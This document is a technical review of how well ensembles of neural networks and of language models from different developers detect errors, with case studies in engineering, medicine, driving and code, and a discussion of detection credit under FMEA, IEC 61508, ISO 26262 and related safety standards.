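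Engineers usually want the total drag, which adds up the forces over the whole surface. The networks' errors at different points are far from independent, so calculating the drag separately for each member, instead of assuming independence, changed the estimated spread by a factor of 15 to 22. Even so, no method's uncertainty ranked the drag errors consistently. Tangsali and colleagues attribute this partly to shared bias.

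Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, studied a smaller problem and found more support for using disagreement among members as a sign of error. They trained forty tiny networks to reproduce a known turbulence formula with two inputs and three outputs, so they could calculate the true error everywhere. In two experiments, they trained the networks on only one part of the input range and tested them on all of it. The ensemble's typical error was 80 to 90 times as large as when the networks were trained on the full range.

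In one of these experiments, the largest errors were not at the points farthest from the training data. The other methods, including dropout and a Gaussian process (a statistical model that bases its uncertainty on the distance to known data points), estimated uncertainty that simply grew with distance, while the ensemble's spread followed the actual errors more closely. The ensemble also had the best likelihood score in both experiments, meaning its predictions gave the true values the highest probability overall.

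But the ensemble was overconfident on inputs just outside its training data. The lack of a warning there is a problem because a system in use will probably receive slightly unfamiliar inputs more often than very unfamiliar ones.

### Brain tumours on damaged scans

Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, trained networks to outline tumours in magnetic resonance scans of the brain. Their results come from three set-ups:

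- They trained five single networks, each on four-fifths of 1,351 scans, and tested each one on the remaining fifth.
- They averaged those five networks to make their entry for a public challenge, which scored it on new scans.
- They trained three networks with different seeds on the same four-fifths of the scans and tested them on 271 scans that none of the three had seen.

Only the three-seed ensemble provides evidence about disagreement. The five averaged networks had overlapping training sets, so each scan in the collection was used to train most of them.

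On undamaged scans, the three-seed ensemble was barely better than one network. The Dice score, which measures how well the predicted and true outlines overlap and is 1 for a perfect match, rose by 0.003 to 0.007. Calibration error fell from about 0.07 to 0.06.

The researchers then damaged the 271 scans with noise, blur, uneven brightness or changed contrast, and ran the networks again. Under the strongest uneven brightness, the single network's Dice score fell from 0.900 to 0.882 and its calibration error rose by about 25%, but its average uncertainty rose by only 5%. The disagreement among the three networks rose by 23% under the same conditions and by 31% under the strongest blur.

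These percentages overstate how sensitive disagreement is, because Shet and colleagues measured it as a variance, which is in squared units. A 23% rise in variance is about an 11% rise in standard deviation, so disagreement responded about twice as strongly as the single network's uncertainty, rather than almost five times as strongly.

A hospital would also need to tell from one scan whether something is wrong. Even if blurring raises average disagreement by 31%, that change could be smaller than the difference between two patients, and the researchers do not report how many damaged scans an alarm would catch. They also measured disagreement only in and around the tumour, in a region they partly defined using the true outline, which a hospital does not have for a new scan.

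Disagreement became slightly worse at locating errors within the scan as the damage grew. It is therefore better suited to flagging whole scans for review than to showing a doctor which part of an outline is wrong.

Most of the errors described in the study's case analysis were omissions. On average, the networks missed 1.6 to 2.5 tumour areas per case, depending on the type of tissue, and marked 0.3 to 1.1 that were not there. In 16% to 19% of cases, they failed to find some of the tumours, typically small ones separate from the main tumour. These counts appear to come from the challenge entry, for which the researchers had no measure of disagreement. They write that a warning signal should ideally catch such cases, but that they could not test this with the challenge results.

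Disagreement between the networks may not catch missed small tumours. If all three networks give a small tumour a probability near zero, the variance is also near zero, and the output looks the same as it would for healthy tissue. The single networks also made the opposite mistake. In 33 scans without any enhancing tumour (tissue that takes up contrast agent), they tended to mark a small area of it. A doctor can notice this mistake more easily because the marked area appears in the output.

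### Object detectors in parallel

An ensemble for driving can combine different models or different cameras as well as different seeds. Two groups applied N-version programming to neural networks at the same workshop in 2019, one led by Hui Xu and the other consisting of Fumio Machida alone. Xu and colleagues counted the share of test cases that every network gets wrong. Later that year, Machida used two measures:

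$$\text{Cov} = 1 - \frac{|\bigcap_i E_i|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{Cer} = 1 - \frac{|\bigcup_i E_i|}{|S|}$$

Here *S* is the set of test inputs and $E_i$ is the subset that network *i* gets wrong. Cov (coverage of errors) is the share of inputs that at least one network gets right, and Cer (certainty) is the share that all of them get right. Cov differs from detection coverage, which is a share of the errors rather than of all inputs.

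Machida and co-authors later studied classifiers that receive differently processed copies of an image, a reliability model for pairs of networks, and perception systems for cars. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) extends the two measures to object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and name the object.

Machida's original measures are too coarse for object detection. Suppose an image shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Neither detector got the whole image right, so Cov and Cer are both 0. Nagao and Machida instead count objects within each image and then average over images. Together the detectors found two of the three objects, so the new measure Cov_OD is 2/3. Both found the person, so Cer_OD is 1/3. A false detection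 also counts as an object that the detector got wrong.

One study used 2,000 images per camera from a driving simulator. The first series of tests added different detectors that all used the central camera. The second used a single detector, YOLOv8n, and added cameras up to 60 cm to either side.

| Number in parallel | Different detectors: Cov_OD | Different detectors: Cer_OD | Different cameras: Cov_OD | Different cameras: Cer_OD |
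|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| 3 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.867 | 0.739 |
| 5 | 0.956 | 0.628 | 0.903 | 0.687 |

Two different detectors reached a Cov_OD of 0.904, about the same as one detector with five cameras. Pairs from the same YOLO family scored about 0.85, while pairs with different designs scored up to 0.93. This contrasts with Meding and colleagues' result that architecture hardly matters, although the detectors here may also differ in their training, and the task is different. The results probably understate the side cameras' performance, because the researchers judged them by which objects the central camera could see, and an object appears in a slightly different place from the side.

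Cov_OD is also the best result any combination of the detectors could achieve, and reaching it would require knowing which detector is right each time. Real voting rules did much worse. Nagao and Machida scored them by mean average precision, a standard detector accuracy measure from 0 to 1. The best single detector scored 0.588, and the best combination, which counts a box if at least two of four detectors draw it, scored 0.609. With five detectors, all three voting rules they tried did worse than the best detector alone. The pair with the highest Cov_OD, FCOS and SSD, scored at most 0.551, while FCOS alone scored 0.570.

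Adding a useless detector can even raise Cov_OD. If detector A finds eight of ten objects and makes no false detections, its Cov_OD is 0.8. If detector B finds nothing and draws ten boxes around empty road, the two detectors share only two errors, but the total count rises from 10 to 20 because it includes the ten false boxes. Their combined Cov_OD is therefore 0.9. The problem is visible in Cer_OD, which falls to 0.

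Nagao and Machida recommend considering both measures, but they treat a low Cer_OD as a sign of useful diversity. They suggest choosing the third detector that has the lowest Cer_OD with each of the first two. This rule would select detector B. In their data it picked a reasonable detector because all the candidates were competent. For an alarm, a low Cer_OD is a direct drawback, since the detectors contradict each other on every object that some get right and others get wrong.

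### The best single member, calibrated

Ensembles often look good because they are compared with an average member or with the raw output of a single network. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, argue that the fair comparison is with the ensemble's best member after calibration, a small correction that turns its scores into realistic probabilities. This correction can have as few as two adjustable numbers, so the ensemble should not get credit for improvements that calibration alone provides.

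One system for recognising AI-generated images ran three published detectors, one of them in three versions, and combined the five scores with a learned model. On 2,000 images of faces, half of them generated, the complete system and its best member each classified 94.7% correctly. Each was right on 81 images that the other got wrong.

The researchers then gave both the best member and the system labelled examples from the same set of faces. The calibrated member was right on 96.6%, and the system with a newly trained combining model on 98.05%. An earlier draft of the paper had claimed that the calibrated member was more accurate, but that draft had calibrated the member on the new faces without retraining the combining model. Singh and colleagues corrected this, although the old claim remains in one sentence about compute requirements.

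The same comparison would be useful for the brain scans, where the ensemble's clearest gain on undamaged images was a fall in calibration error from 0.07 to 0.06. Calibrating one network might have done as much with a third of the computation. The usual calibration methods don't change how a network ranks its answers from most to least doubtful. An alarm depends on that ranking, so an ensemble has to improve it to be a better alarm than one calibrated network. In the brain study, the probability that a wrong point in the scan looked more doubtful than a right one was only 0.004 to 0.009 higher for the ensemble.

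The face study also provides a rare count of confident errors. The original system was wrong on 106 images, but it gave a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1 on only seven of them. Sending every answer with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 to a person would have caught the other 99 errors, though Singh and colleagues do not report how many correct answers the person would also have had to review.

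The real and generated faces turned out to have been saved with different JPEG compression settings, so a program could tell them apart by compression alone. Several of the detectors rely on fine pixel patterns that compression changes. They may all have been using the same shortcut, in which case their agreement is weak evidence of how they would perform on other images. On 80 screenshots, no detector was reliably better than guessing. The screenshots had lost the compression difference, but they also showed different subjects, so the cause remains uncertain.

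Parts of the system can also fail together because they share a component. The three versions of one detector use the same image preparation step, which breaks on a single-pixel image. Four of the five scores were then missing, and the remaining detector gave a probability of only 0.019 that the image was generated. The combining model, which had never learned to handle missing scores, raised this to 0.9985. A rule requiring scores from at least two different kinds of detector would have made the system withhold its answer.

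### How rare an error these studies could find

If an ensemble had made no shared errors in one of these tests, its true rate of shared errors could still be as high as the value in the table, at 95% confidence.

| Study | Test cases | Highest rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Chavare | 5 simulated crashes | 45% |
| Tangsali and colleagues | 100 cars of one body style | 3% |
| Shet and colleagues | 271 scans | 1.1% |
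| Nagao and Machida | 2,000 images per camera | 0.15% |
| Singh and colleagues | 2,000 faces | 0.15% |

The figure for the driving images is optimistic, because neighbouring images from one drive are too alike to count as separate tests. For the same reason, Chavare's 101 time steps per run do not amount to 505 independent tests. If an error that every member shares occurs once in 10,000 inputs, a test with 2,000 independent inputs has only an 18% chance of including even one.

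The larger number of points inside a scan or on a car's surface doesn't help much either. Averages over those points show how well the ensemble's spread matches its error on typical inputs, and a rare input that misleads every member would barely change them.

The measured spread is uncertain when an ensemble has few members. Tangsali and colleagues estimate that five networks determine a standard deviation only to within about 35%, and their formula gives 50% for the three networks in the brain study. They repeated the training of their other two methods with different seeds, but they trained only one ensemble of five networks. Repeating the ensemble training would matter because one bad network changed the width of the band severalfold in the bumper-beam study.

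## Surveys of shared errors among separately built language models

Language models from different developers differ in much more than a random seed, because each company makes its own choices about how to filter the training text, what architecture and size to use, and how to tune the model's answers. As in Littlewood and Miller's model, they could in principle fail together less often than they would if their errors were independent. If they still share many errors, an ensemble whose members differ only in seed is unlikely to do better.

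Developers of different language models also draw on much of the same public web text, aim for high scores on the same benchmarks and use similar training methods. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu (2026) consider AI models that vote on changes to a computer system, such as giving an account write access to live services. Several models can follow the voting rules and still approve the same harmful change, because they may share ancestry, training text, prompts, retrieved documents or tools. He and Yu conclude that adding a model from another company makes the vote safer only if it measurably lowers the chance that many models approve the same invalid change. Their paper is theoretical, but several recent studies have measured how often models from different developers fail together.

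### The same wrong option on a law exam

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested fifteen models from twelve developers on 305 multiple-choice questions, each with one right and three wrong options. The models had no internet access. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 90.5%, and Cohere's Command R lowest, at 57.7%. The average was 74.6%.

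On questions that models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers attribute this to shared misconceptions, often prompted by an attractive wrong option. They do not explain the calculation or give a figure for chance. If 87% is how often two failing models matched, it is far above chance, since two models guessing among three wrong options would match a third of the time. If it is the share of failing models that picked the most popular wrong option, the excess is only moderate, because two guessers would average 67% and a question that only one model missed would count as 100%.

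A majority vote of all fifteen models scored 84.3%, ten points better than the average model and six points worse than the best one. If every model had erred independently at the average rate, at least eight of the fifteen would have been right on about 98% of questions. Manrique and colleagues add that for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right, and that no rule for combining the answers can recover this knowledge without supervision. But they tested only a simple majority, and a vote among the four strongest models might have done better.

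The counts support comparing the models' answers more than they support voting. All fifteen models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five. An alarm that went off whenever the models' answers differed would therefore miss at most five of any model's errors, about 6% of the average model's total. It would also go off on the other 205 questions, including 181 of the 276 that Gemini answered correctly.

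The five questions that every model got wrong are not clear-cut errors either. The right answer to two of them was "both" or "none", and the models chose a concrete option instead. Another depended on a document that the researchers had not supplied, and they classed the last two as ambiguous or a matter of contested doctrine. As with the photographs that every image classifier got wrong, someone has to check the questions before counting them as model errors.

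### Synchronized failure in radiology

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, on 200 text-only radiology questions with four or five options each. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could lead to serious harm if a doctor acted on them.

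The researchers also built four ensembles of three models, each deciding by majority vote. They use the term "synchronized failure" for cases where all three members choose the same wrong option, an error that comparing the members' answers cannot catch. Across the four ensembles, this happened on an average of 5.9% of questions when the models saw only the question, and 6.5% when they also received passages from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference.

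Published results for two ensembles show how many of the vote's errors were unanimous. One combined mid-sized models from Alibaba, Google and Mistral, and the other combined large models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek.

| Ensemble and material | Vote wrong (of 200) | All three chose the same wrong option | Share of the vote's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized, question only | 27 | 9 | 33% |
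| Mid-sized, with passages | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Large, question only | 29 | 14 | 48% |
| Large, with passages | 26 | 18 | 69% |

With the passages, the large ensemble's vote became slightly more accurate, but a larger share of its remaining errors was unanimous. This is probably because all three models received the same passages for each question, so an unhelpful passage could mislead them all. The system's builder would then have introduced a common cause of error. However, the rise from 14 to 18 questions is small enough to be due to chance.

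Wind and colleagues describe synchronized failure as a new failure mode that ensembles introduce. Each member would have given the same wrong answer on its own, so the ensemble doesn't add these errors. But a doctor may trust the wrong answer more because three models agree on it.

A check for low confidence would not have caught most of the harmful errors. Confidence here means how consistently a model answered when asked the same question repeatedly. Across the 34 models, average confidence was 94.9% on right answers and 87.8% on wrong answers that could lead to serious harm. About two-thirds of those harmful errors had a confidence of at least 80%.

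The errors were also concentrated on certain questions. On at least two questions, all 34 models answered incorrectly, and on fifteen, more than half of the models chose a harmful option. When the models received a short explanation written by a clinician who knew the answer, the rate of harmful errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. No real system has such an explanation available, so this reduction is an upper limit on what better evidence could do. The ensembles, by contrast, did slightly worse on average than their best members.

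### Coding agents repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 missile-interceptor specification to AI coding agents, which write and test programs with little human help. They paired five agent tools with 23 models and asked each pairing for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 random tests, the same screen the students' programs had faced. The researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs.

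They used the same test of independence as Knight and Leveson. If program *i* fails with probability $p_i$ and failures are independent, the probability that two or more programs fail on an input is

$$P(\text{two or more fail}) = 1-\prod_i(1-p_i)-\sum_i p_i\prod_{j\neq i}(1-p_j)$$

This predicts about 115 such inputs in a million, and the researchers observed 429.

Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed, including all eleven that OpenAI's Codex tool got through the screen. The other 21 had very similar failures. Ron and colleagues report how many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Those counts are possible only if sixteen programs, spread over all three languages and several tools, failed on an identical set of 419 inputs and two others shared a different set.

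The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the specification's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has radius 5, and the circle through all three has radius 13. If the limit is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

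The sixteen identical programs are enough to make two programs picked at random from the 48 fail together on about 45 inputs in a million on average. A single program fails on 387 in a million. So when one program fails, a second fails with it at least 11% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the students' programs. The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but they shared a larger fraction of their failures.

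Ron and colleagues also tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs under majority voting. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. They call this their strongest evidence that the method is useful. But more than half of single-program failures came from one bad program that failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the single-program average would have been 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program. About four-fifths of the groups that failed contained at least two of the sixteen programs with identical failures, which majority voting cannot correct.

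### How much of the expected gain voting achieves

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of tasks but simpler tools in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They prompted twelve models directly, without an agent, to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed basic tests, then measured the benefit of voting among the rest.

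Their measure, redundancy effectiveness, is the share of the gain expected from independent failures that voting actually achieves:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{R_{\text{vote}}-R_{\text{single}}}{R_{\text{independent}}-R_{\text{single}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{single}}$ is the average reliability of one program, $R_{\text{vote}}$ is the reliability of the voting group, and $R_{\text{independent}}$ is the reliability the group would have if its members failed independently. Reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for a group of five. Independent failures would have given about 0.95, so the effectiveness was 0.44.

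| Programs in the group | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from one style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped most, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. But no mixture was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, reached 0.98 alone, while the strongest pair reached 0.97. (The absolute figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's other counts. About 40% of all programs passed every test and 19% passed only the basic ones, which would make about 68% of the retained programs fully correct, not 88%. Averaging by problem may explain some of the difference.)

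The independence baseline assumes that all tests are equally hard, so uneven difficulty alone could keep the effectiveness below 1, even if the models had learned no flaws in common.

To see which programs failed together, Nogueira and colleagues counted the tests that each pair both failed. If program *i* fails $F_i$ of *T* tests and program *j* fails $F_j$, independence predicts $F_iF_j/T$ shared failures. They divided the excess over this number by its standard deviation to get a score, *z*. The score is easier to read as an error correlation, because the two are related by

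$$z = \rho\sqrt{T-1}$$

With ten ordinary tests per problem, *z* cannot exceed 3, so the average of 2.04 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68. For tests at the limits of the allowed input, the average was 3.39, which the researchers interpret as much stronger dependence. But part of that rise comes from having more tests. With about twenty per problem, 3.39 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.77.

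Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault: they looked only at overall quantities, such as a grid's dimensions, and ignored how its values were arranged. The researchers call such variety an illusion of diversity. It can still be useful for an alarm that compares outputs, because the alarm can detect errors with a shared cause as long as the wrong outputs differ.

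A system can detect some of the shared failures, such as timeouts and crashes, without comparing programs. On another problem, 254 programs used a slow method and ran out of time on large inputs, and on a third, many programs crashed because they reserved too much memory. The voting figures count these failures the same way as silent wrong answers, so the figures can't be converted into detection coverage.

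### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

If models become more alike as they improve, today's measurements will overstate the protection that future ensembles offer. Manrique and colleagues grouped their models by how often they chose the same option, and found that the four strongest clustered tightly even though each came from a different developer. They interpret this as a shared frontier of competence.

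That result follows largely from accuracy. Gemini and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 90.5% and 86.9% of questions correctly, so they would have given the same answer about 79% of the time even if their errors were independent. For the two weakest models, the figure is about 40%. Comparing the strong models' errors would require a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone, such as error consistency.

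Studies that isolate errors have mixed results on whether larger or stronger models share more of them. In the radiology test, the ensemble of large models had more synchronized failures than the mid-sized one, though neither ensemble was consistently more accurate. Nogueira and colleagues found that strong models shared fewer failures with other models than weak ones did, and they suggest that strong models avoid simple errors that many weak ones make. Their *z* scores correspond to a correlation of about 0.27 between GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the least similar pair, and about 0.8 between Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, one of the most similar. Designers should therefore measure shared errors among the particular models they are considering instead of relying on a general trend.

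### Confident errors that other models expose

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. A common way to check a language model is to ask it the same question several times and distrust answers that vary. This fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time, so the researchers also compared its answers with those of other models.

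Let *s* be the average similarity in meaning among one model's own answers, and *c* the average similarity between its answers and those of the other models. The uncertainty from repeated sampling is 1 − *s*, the disagreement between models is *s* − *c*, and the two add up to 1 − *c*. If a model always answers "Lyon" and the others always answer "Bordeaux", the uncertainty from repeated sampling is zero but the disagreement between models is high.

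One study tested five models of seven to nine billion parameters from different developers on ten tasks, including factual questions, translation and summaries. Each uncertainty estimate used ten answers, either all from one model or two from each of the five. The study measured how often a wrong answer received a higher uncertainty than a right one, where guessing would give 0.5. Adding the other models raised this figure by 0.13 to 0.15 on the three tasks that benefited most. On short factual questions, the figure rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the 5% of answers that a model repeated most consistently, the other models disagreed more with the wrong ones than with the right ones.

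This is compatible with the high rates of shared errors in the other studies because the baselines differ. The voting studies compare real ensembles with independent ones, while Hamidieh and colleagues compare an ensemble with one model questioned repeatedly. Suppose a model makes 100 errors that it repeats every time, and other models make the same mistake on 60 of them. Repeated sampling catches none of the errors and comparing the models' answers catches 40, but independent models would have caught nearly all 100.

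How often models make the same error also depends on the form of the answer. A four-option exam question has only three wrong answers, and its author may have designed one of them to be tempting. A model that must name a person or a date can go wrong in many ways, so two models that both fail are more likely to give different answers. Hamidieh and colleagues found that their method worked best where models tended to agree when right and differ when wrong. It worked worst on tasks such as summarization, where many different answers are correct and disagreement does not indicate an error.

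The method helped little on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When each model declined to answer the 20% of questions with the highest uncertainty, accuracy on the rest was 73.0% with the combined measure and 75.0% with repeated sampling alone, although the combined measure was slightly better when averaged over all cut-offs. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small benefit to the variety of valid answers. Another possible reason is that models trained on the same web text have learned the same misconceptions. The researchers accept that disagreement will underestimate uncertainty if the models have similar training data.

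He and Yu cite two other studies consistent with these results. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that polling models about what is true can reinforce shared misconceptions, and Turkmen and colleagues found that correlated errors limit the gains from majority voting.

### Errors in levels and errors in differences

Shared errors do less harm when the system needs a comparison instead of an absolute value. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models from four families answer 60 questions from international opinion surveys as if they were random people from each of 12 countries. Zerhoudi compared their averaged answers with the real survey results and counted an estimate as invalid if it was off by more than ten percentage points, after allowing for sampling error.

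Disagreement among the six models was a better predictor of invalid estimates when the models estimated the difference between two countries than when they estimated the level in one country. The models disagreed more about a randomly chosen invalid estimate than a randomly chosen valid one 87% of the time for differences and 71% of the time for levels.

Zerhoudi explains this through errors that all the models share. Suppose 40% of people in Kenya and 25% in Germany choose an option, and every model puts both figures 15 points too high. The models agree on 55% and 40%, which are both wrong, but the 15-point difference between the countries is exactly right because the shared bias cancels. Disagreement among the models could not have detected that bias. In Zerhoudi's data, 58% of the variance in the errors was common to all six models, and 65% of that common part was the same in every country.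 The rest of the common part, about a fifth of the total variance, varied by country, so it remains in the differences between countries, and comparing the models still does not detect it.

Zerhoudi also estimated the bias for each question from real answers in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five. The average error in levels fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, and the disagreement scores did not change.

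This test gives little support to the claim that cancellation explains the gap between 87% and 71%. If cancellation explained it, removing the bias from the levels should have made disagreement a better predictor of the remaining errors. Instead, the figure for levels went from 72% to 71%, with an uncertainty of about five points either way. The correction was imperfect, but something else probably contributes to the gap.

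Zerhoudi's results also agree with those of Hamidieh and colleagues on repeated sampling. For five of the six models, variation among a model's answers predicted its invalid differences only 51% to 58% of the time, barely better than guessing. Disagreement with the other models predicted them 75% to 80% of the time on the same estimates. Pooling the variation within all six models worked as well as comparing them, so the advantage came from using several models, not from a particular formula.

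Disagreement among the models was only modestly useful as a warning sign. Zerhoudi simulated sending the 20% of differences with the most disagreement to human respondents. The share of invalid estimates fell from 63.7% to 54.8% among the remaining differences, counting only those where the data could settle whether the estimate was valid.

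## How much detection credit an ensemble can earn in a hazard analysis

In an FMEA, an analyst has to turn evidence about shared errors into a detection rating for each failure mode, and an assessor has to accept the rating. Functional-safety standards provide rating scales, but these are meant mainly for hardware faults and pre-release tests.

### Detection ratings and coverage levels

FMEA teams rate detection from 1 to 10, with 1 for a failure that the controls will almost certainly catch and 10 for one they cannot catch. The ratings in between traditionally have verbal labels such as "remote", "moderate" and "very high", not percentages. Many teams multiply the ratings for severity, occurrence and detection and work on the largest products first. Lowering a detection rating from 10 to 5 therefore halves the product and makes the failure mode seem less urgent.

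The detection rating traditionally describes how well tests would catch a design fault before release, but an ensemble alarm works while the system is in use. The FMEA handbook that the American and German car industries published in 2019 rates such monitoring on a separate scale, also from 1 to 10.

Under IEC 61508, designers can claim low (60%), medium (90%) or high (99%) diagnostic coverage, the standard's term for detection coverage. At these levels, diagnostics cut undetected failures by factors of 2.5, 10 and 100.

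Ensembles whose members differ only by chance have trouble reaching the low level. Doran and Reif's convolutional digit readers had a coverage of 50%. For Hepburn and colleagues' separately trained ResNets and Meding and colleagues' thirteen ImageNet networks, the published counts establish only that coverage was at least 52% and 54%, respectively. The fifteen language models in the Colombian law test would reach the medium level, because comparing all their answers misses at most about 6% of the average model's errors. However, their answers differed on two-thirds of the questions.

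Coverage also depends on which network acts and which one checks it. Doran and Reif paired a fully connected network, which misclassified 160 of 10,000 digits, with a convolutional one that misclassified 42. Both gave the same wrong digit on 19 images. Coverage is 88% if the fully connected network acts and the convolutional one checks it, but 55% if they swap roles, although the same 19 errors go undetected either way. Because a builder could raise coverage by having the less accurate network act, an FMEA should record the rate of undetected errors alongside coverage.

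The coverage levels come from hardware engineering. The annex on coverage still concerns hardware elements in the draft of the next edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). A network's wrong answers are systematic failures, like faults in a design, and the standard addresses those mainly through requirements on how engineers develop and test a system. It is reasonable to borrow the levels for an ensemble, but an ensemble that meets one does not necessarily comply with the standard.

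### When two channels count as independent

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, lets designers split a strict safety requirement between two redundant elements so that each has to meet a less strict one. Designers must use a dependent failure analysis to show that the elements are sufficiently independent. They look for faults in one element that would make the other fail (cascading failures) and for single causes that would make both fail (common cause failures). Duplicating the same device or software does not justify a less strict requirement unless the analysis shows that the copies are sufficiently independent or that the common causes lead to a safe state.

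Analysts work through typical ways in which elements are coupled. An ensemble whose members differ only in their random seeds has nearly all of them:

| Coupling | In the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Shared input | Every member receives the same camera image |
| Components of the same type | All members have the same architecture |
| Shared development | All members learn from the same images and labels, prepared by the same team |
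| Shared resources | The members often run on the same processor and power supply |

Separate processors would remove only the last of these.

Kirchner et al. (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, propose a network with a separate encoder, or input stage, for each kind of sensor data. They write that the encoders' independence "structurally parallels" the requirement for freedom from common cause failures, but a structural parallel does not replace a dependent failure analysis. The network also merges the encoders' results before it produces an output, so there are no independent answers to compare.

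### Newer documents on learned components

According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448, a related standard on hazards that arise without any fault, explicitly mentions deep neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), fills some of this gap and recommends redundancy among other measures.

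A recommendation to use redundancy does not by itself earn an ensemble detection credit. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) restates that document's requirements and applies them to a road-sign detector. Developers must argue that their architectural measures are effective, so the builder of an ensemble has to show what it achieves. In Hawkins's example, developers train many distinct candidate models and deploy one. Keeping a few of the others as checkers would require no extra training, but developers would still have to measure which errors the checkers catch.

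The analyst also needs to know how much coverage is enough. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes error-rate targets have already been derived for the AI component, when none exist for cars that drive themselves but can call on a human to take over. Redundancy makes such targets harder to derive. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, call it an open challenge to divide a system's reliability target between two channels that may fail on the same hard inputs.

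For industry in general, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), has a short clause titled "Redundancy, ensemble concepts and diversity", which follows one on supervision functions that keep a system's behaviour within safe limits. As a technical report, it offers guidance, not requirements. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes planned further guidance on the same subject.

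UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third edition of UL 4600, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It uses a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The passage of UL 4600 that GlobalSpec reproduces lists the effects of incomplete or biased training and test data among the matters to consider. Anyone who claims credit for an ensemble would have to address those effects, since such data can mislead every member.

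The published edition of IEC 61508 is from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the third edition. The draft of its hardware and system part adds requirements for diagnostic functions and for analysing common cause failures.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A car uses one network, the acting network, to read speed-limit signs, and four others trained from different seeds check its labels. Each of the five is wrong on 2% of signs. An alarm goes off whenever any checker's label differs from the acting network's. In a test on 10,000 signs, the acting network makes 200 errors and the alarm flags 110 of them, so coverage is 55%.

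If the five networks erred independently, all of them would be wrong on the same sign with probability

$$0.02^5 = 3.2\times10^{-9}$$

or 3.2 times in a billion signs. In the test, all five gave the same wrong label on 90 signs in 10,000, which is almost three million times as often.

The analyst now finds that 40 of the 200 errors have the same cause. In each, dirt had filled the gaps in the 3 on a "30" sign, and the network read 80. The training photographs showed only clean signs, so none of the networks learned to handle the dirt. The other 160 errors come from glare, blur, distance and odd angles.

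| Cause | Errors | Flagged | Coverage | 95% interval | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt on 30 signs | 40 | 2 | 5% | 1% to 17% | 38 |
| Other causes | 160 | 108 | 67.5% | 60% to 75% | 52 |
| All errors | 200 | 110 | 55% | 48% to 62% | 90 |

An FMEA has a separate row for each failure mode because modes differ in severity, and they also differ in how often they are detected. Reading 80 on a 30 sign could kill someone, whereas many of the other errors may be confusions between neighbouring limits. If the analyst applied the average coverage of 55% to the dirty signs, they would predict 18 missed errors, but the test had 38.

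Using average coverage can also assign detection credit to the wrong row of the hazard analysis. Suppose there had been 1,000 errors from other causes, again with 67.5% coverage. Overall coverage would be 65%, enough for the low level, but the alarm would still miss 95% of the errors on dirty signs. A team that gives no credit below 60% coverage would rate detection at 10 for dirty signs and perhaps 7 for the other causes.

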